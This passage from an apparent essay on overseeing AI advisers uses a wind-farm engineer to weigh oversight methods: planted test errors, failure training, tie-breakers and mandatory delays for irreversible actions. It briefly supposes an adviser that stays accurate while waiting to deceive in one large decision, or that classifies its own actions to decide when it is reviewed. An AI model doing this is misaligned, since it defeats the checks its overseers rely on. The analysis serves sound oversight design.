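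Answering first could also make the engineer too stubborn. She disagrees with the system in 320 of 1,000 cases, and the system is right in 285 of those. Suppose that in these disagreements she vetoes 10% of the good recommendations and 20% of the bad ones without the procedure, and 30% and 60% with it. The procedure then leads her to stop 14 more bad recommendations but block 57 more good ones. Even before counting her time, this is worthwhile only if following bad advice does more than about four times as much harm as blocking good advice. The owner could limit the time by asking for a first answer on a random tenth of orders, though the engineer might then practise too little to keep her skill.

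She could also write down anything, then change her answer after seeing the recommendation. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes a stricter record for work that people delegate to AI agents. For every important choice, the record would include the condition that would have reversed it, in a form that someone else can test. Otherwise, Lumbroso argues, an outsider can't tell a real decision from a rubber stamp.

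The engineer might write that she approved leaving a turbine running because the bearing was cool, and that she would have stopped it above 80°C. A colleague could later give her a similar case with the bearing at 90°C and see whether she stops the turbine. If she approves leaving it running again, her stated reason probably had little to do with her first approval. Lumbroso proposes a comparable test for agents, scoring a record by whether a reader can use it to predict what the agent does when the case changes.

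Such records would also expose bad vetoes. Lumbroso cites a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges departed from identical risk scores in ways that varied with the defendant's race. The judges did not have to record their individual reasons in a form others could assess, and the pattern appeared only in a later statistical study. But Lumbroso supports the proposal mainly with examples from the author's own projects, which it describes as illustrations, not controlled evidence. A busy engineer could also have an AI write her conditions.

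### Training on failures

Employers can also let people experience the system's failures before they rely on it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tried this with an automatic aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated industrial process. Participants who had seen rare failures of the aid during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. The experiment had only 24 participants, so it gives much less evidence about how often such training stops people from following a wrong diagnosis.

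Training of this kind gives people the experience of doubting the system and being right, which they rarely get when the system has a good record. In the engineer's only confirmed disagreement with her system, the system was right. If she practised on a dozen old cases in which it had failed, she would learn both that it fails and what its failures look like.

Merely seeing errors doesn't seem to be enough. Peters and Scharlau's participants saw dozens of wrong answers but performed no better after the run of bad advice than before it. The benefit of training may also fade. In the small trial with silent coding defects, programmers' vigilance seemed to lapse after a single correct task. That is some reason to repeat the training every few months, though doing so takes up the engineer's time. A software update could also make the old failures a poor guide to the new ones.

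### Planted errors

Airports train baggage screeners and measure their performance with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A wind farm could similarly occasionally replace a good recommendation with a bad one, and cancel any resulting order before a crew acted on it. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands worked the same way.

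Suppose the engineer reviews 500 recommendations, including ten planted errors, and catches four of the ten. Her catch rate is 40%, but with only ten planted errors, the 95% interval runs from about 17% to 69%. She may be missing most bad recommendations or catching most of them.

The owner would learn even less from her veto rate. If the other 490 recommendations were sound and she signed them all, she vetoed 0.8% of the total. An engineer who caught all ten errors would have vetoed only 2%. Without the planted errors, both would have vetoed nothing, and the owner could not have told them apart.

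The interval narrows slowly as the number of planted errors grows:

| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 17–69% |
| 50 | 20 | 28–54% |
| 100 | 40 | 31–50% |
| 400 | 160 | 35–45% |

About 100 planted errors are therefore enough to estimate the engineer's catch rate to within ten percentage points. At ten planted errors per 500 recommendations, that takes 5,000 recommendations. To check whether her veto is weakening, the owner would need about 80 planted errors in each of the two periods he compares, which would give him an 80% chance of detecting a fall in her catch rate from 80% to 60%. A small wind farm may never reach those numbers for one engineer, but a company with 50 engineers could estimate their average catch rate within months.

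The owner must also count the sound recommendations she blocks. Someone who vetoed 40% of all orders at random would catch about four in ten planted errors too, but would block roughly 196 of the 490 sound recommendations.

Planting errors makes the system look less reliable than it is. If the real system is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, planting ten errors in every 500 raises the error rate the engineer sees from 0.1% to about 2.1%. That may keep her alert, but it may also make her reject more good advice, because her objections prove right more often than they would without the tests. The owner can reduce this problem by telling her that tests occur and revealing each one afterwards, so that she can keep separate records for real and planted recommendations. He also needs a reliable way to cancel planted orders, since one that reached a crew could wreck a gearbox.

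### Separate judgements and a tie-breaker

In all these procedures, a person still decides whether to accept an AI's advice. Berger and colleagues studied a procedure that removes that decision. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie.

The researchers calculated how this would have worked on ten existing datasets rather than running a live trial. The datasets held over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases, including skin cancer, colonoscopies, fake videos, news headlines, online reviews and predictions of rearrest. For each case, the researchers tried every pair of people who had judged it without AI help, using one as the first judge and the other as the tie-breaker. They then compared the results with those of people who had received the AI's advice in the usual way.

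Separate judgement was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval of 3.73 to 5.27. In the five datasets where the same people worked both with and without advice, the least accurate third gained 8 points, the middle third 3.2 and the most accurate third 1.9.

Even when the AI's advice came with explanations, separate judgement did better in 11 of 16 comparisons, about as well in two and worse in three. All three worse results came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time and so made poor tie-breakers.

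The gain came from how the two procedures settled disagreements. The first person and the AI disagreed in about a third of all cases, made up of 21% where the AI was right and 13% where it was wrong (figures are rounded).

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Correct final answers with ordinary advice | Correct final answers with a tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 34% | 71% |
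| AI was wrong | 80% | 47% |

People who got ordinary advice mostly kept their own answers. This helped when the AI was wrong, but they took its advice in only 34% of the disagreements in which it was right. The tie-breaker did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right more often than not.

Berger and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate two reasons for the poor use of advice. Let H be the share of right advice that people follow when they disagree with it, and F the share of wrong advice. Then

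ability to tell right advice from wrong: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

reluctance to take advice: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. People who could not tell right advice from wrong would have a d′ of 0, and those who followed 84% of right advice and 16% of wrong advice would have a d′ of about 2. From the averages above, H is 34% and F is 20%, which gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. So people were poor at telling when the AI was right, and they also took its advice too rarely.

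If they had been just as weak at telling right advice from wrong but not reluctant to take it, they would have followed about 58% of right advice and 42% of wrong advice. They would have settled about 20 of every 34 disagreements correctly, instead of 17 or 18. This supports the view that people reject too much good advice, at least when the AI is about this good and they have no long record of losing to it.

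Separate judgement produces more correct decisions overall than ordinary advice, but it also lets more of the AI's mistakes through, which is awkward for anyone trying to preserve a veto. When the AI was wrong, separate judgement was 11.9 percentage points less accurate than ordinary advice. An owner who mainly wants to avoid a few disastrous recommendations might reasonably prefer ordinary advice, even though it leads people to reject more good suggestions.

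The procedure also takes more labor, because it needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the best experts for that role. In real use, though, a tie-breaker who sees only disputed cases may realize that the AI disagrees with a colleague. If she can guess which answer is the AI's, she may defer to it. The people in the simulation could not defer in this way, because they had judged the cases without knowing about any dispute. An employer could make tie-breakers less sure which cases are disputed by sending them ordinary cases as well.

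A much better system changes the result. Suppose a second engineer, also right 70% of the time, settles the 320 disagreements between the first engineer and the system at the wind farm. If her errors are independent, she settles 224 of them correctly. Adding the 665 cases that the first engineer and the system both get right gives 889 correct decisions, compared with 950 if everyone followed the system. The second engineer would stop about 25 of the system's 50 bad recommendations but would also block about 85 good ones. To match the system's accuracy, she would have to be right in 89% of the disputed cases.

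### When reviewers can't recognise the errors

All of these procedures are less reliable when the adviser is superhuman. Green asks how people can oversee a system that is better at the task than they are, as Bainbridge did before there were AI advisers. Having the engineer record an answer before seeing the system's preserves the engineer's opinion, but that opinion may still be wrong nearly every time the two conflict. Training on the system's failures requires examples that the trainers understand.

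Planted errors can overstate how well a reviewer catches real ones. Whoever plants them has to know that they are errors, so planted errors tend to be the kind that people can recognise. Suppose only 20% of the system's real errors are of that kind, and an engineer catches 90% of those and 5% of the rest. She would catch about 90% of the planted errors but only 22% of the real ones. Planting more errors of the same kind would make the 90% estimate more precise, but it would not bring it closer to the share of real errors she catches.

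Real mistakes would make a better test. The owner could save every recommendation that later proved wrong and show each one, with the original data, to an engineer who didn't know the outcome. He could also pay for a search for failures. One such search used a program to expose KataGo's weakness with encircled groups, which people could then recognise. But both sources leave out errors that nobody discovers.

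A second AI might recognise errors that people can't. Anthropic's automatic check blocked far more of the dangerous commands than its human testers refused. But the engineer would then have to decide how far to trust the second AI, which may make the same mistakes as the first if both were trained on similar data.

Someone who can't judge individual recommendations may still be able to oversee their results. In the layer that Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, people watch how a system performs over many cases. If gearbox failures at the wind farm double, the owner can suspend the system without knowing which recommendations were wrong. This works for frequent, measurable harms that the wind farm can survive. It would come too late to prevent a single decision from dismantling the wrong turbines.

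### Vetoes tied to stakes

In the procedures above, the engineer vetoes a recommendation because she thinks it is wrong, and that kind of veto weakens as she loses arguments. An organisation can instead require a delay or a second review for certain actions. For example, it might prohibit anyone from dismantling a turbine until 30 days after the recommendation. The rule would apply even if the engineer didn't think the system had made a mistake, so her lost arguments about bearings wouldn't weaken it.

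Article 14 contains a rule of this kind for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. However accurate the system has been, an organisation may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law may waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, which include some of the uses in which a false match could do the most harm.

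A second review helps most when the reviewers make different mistakes. If each catches 40% of bad recommendations and their misses are independent, together they catch 64%, but if they miss the same ones, the second review adds nothing. Two engineers who read the same persuasive summary are likely to miss many of the same errors, so the second should start from the original data. Adding a third reviewer with similar expertise won't catch errors that neither of the first two could detect.

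A delay can work even when no reviewer can see the error, provided something may come to light in the meantime. A sensor might fail, a new inspection report might arrive, or another site might discover the same fault. The delay is worth having when

chance of error × share of errors revealed during the delay × harm > cost of the delay.

Suppose wrongly dismantling part of the wind farm would cost €10 million, one such recommendation in 100 is wrong, and waiting a month would reveal a fifth of the errors in time. The wait is then worth up to €20,000 per recommendation. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, it is worth up to €2,000.

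So the adviser's record still matters when the owner decides which actions need a delay. The calculation resembles the cost threshold for a single veto, but it uses the system's error rate in decisions of this kind instead of the chance that the engineer is right about one of them. Irreversible decisions are usually rare, so the record of them is short and provides little evidence of the error rate. Even after 300 correct decisions in a row, an error rate of 1% would remain plausible, and a wind farm might dismantle turbines only once in 20 years. The system's being right about thousands of bearings would be a poor reason to shorten the delay, because an adviser waiting to deceive the owner in one large decision would have been right about them too.

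A 30-day delay could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent if, for example, the system recommends stopping a turbine because its gearbox is about to fail. The rule therefore needs a safe state for the waiting period. For a turbine this usually means switching it off, but a surgeon with a bleeding patient has no safe way to wait.

These rules can also weaken. After ten years of delays that revealed no errors, a manager will see many drawbacks and no visible benefit, and may start granting exemptions. Staff can split one large action into several small ones that escape the rule. If the system itself classifies actions as reversible or not, it decides when people get to review it. The rules are harder to evade if they define irreversible actions by plain facts, such as whether the action destroys the only copy of a file or removes a part that takes a year to replace.

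The rule gives the owner time, but somebody has to use it. If the engineer signs on the thirtieth day without having looked at anything new, the owner has paid for a month's delay and learned only what turned up by itself. The owner could give her a specific task for the month, such as ordering an independent inspection or looking for a fact the system didn't have. She can do that without believing she is a better judge of turbines than the system.
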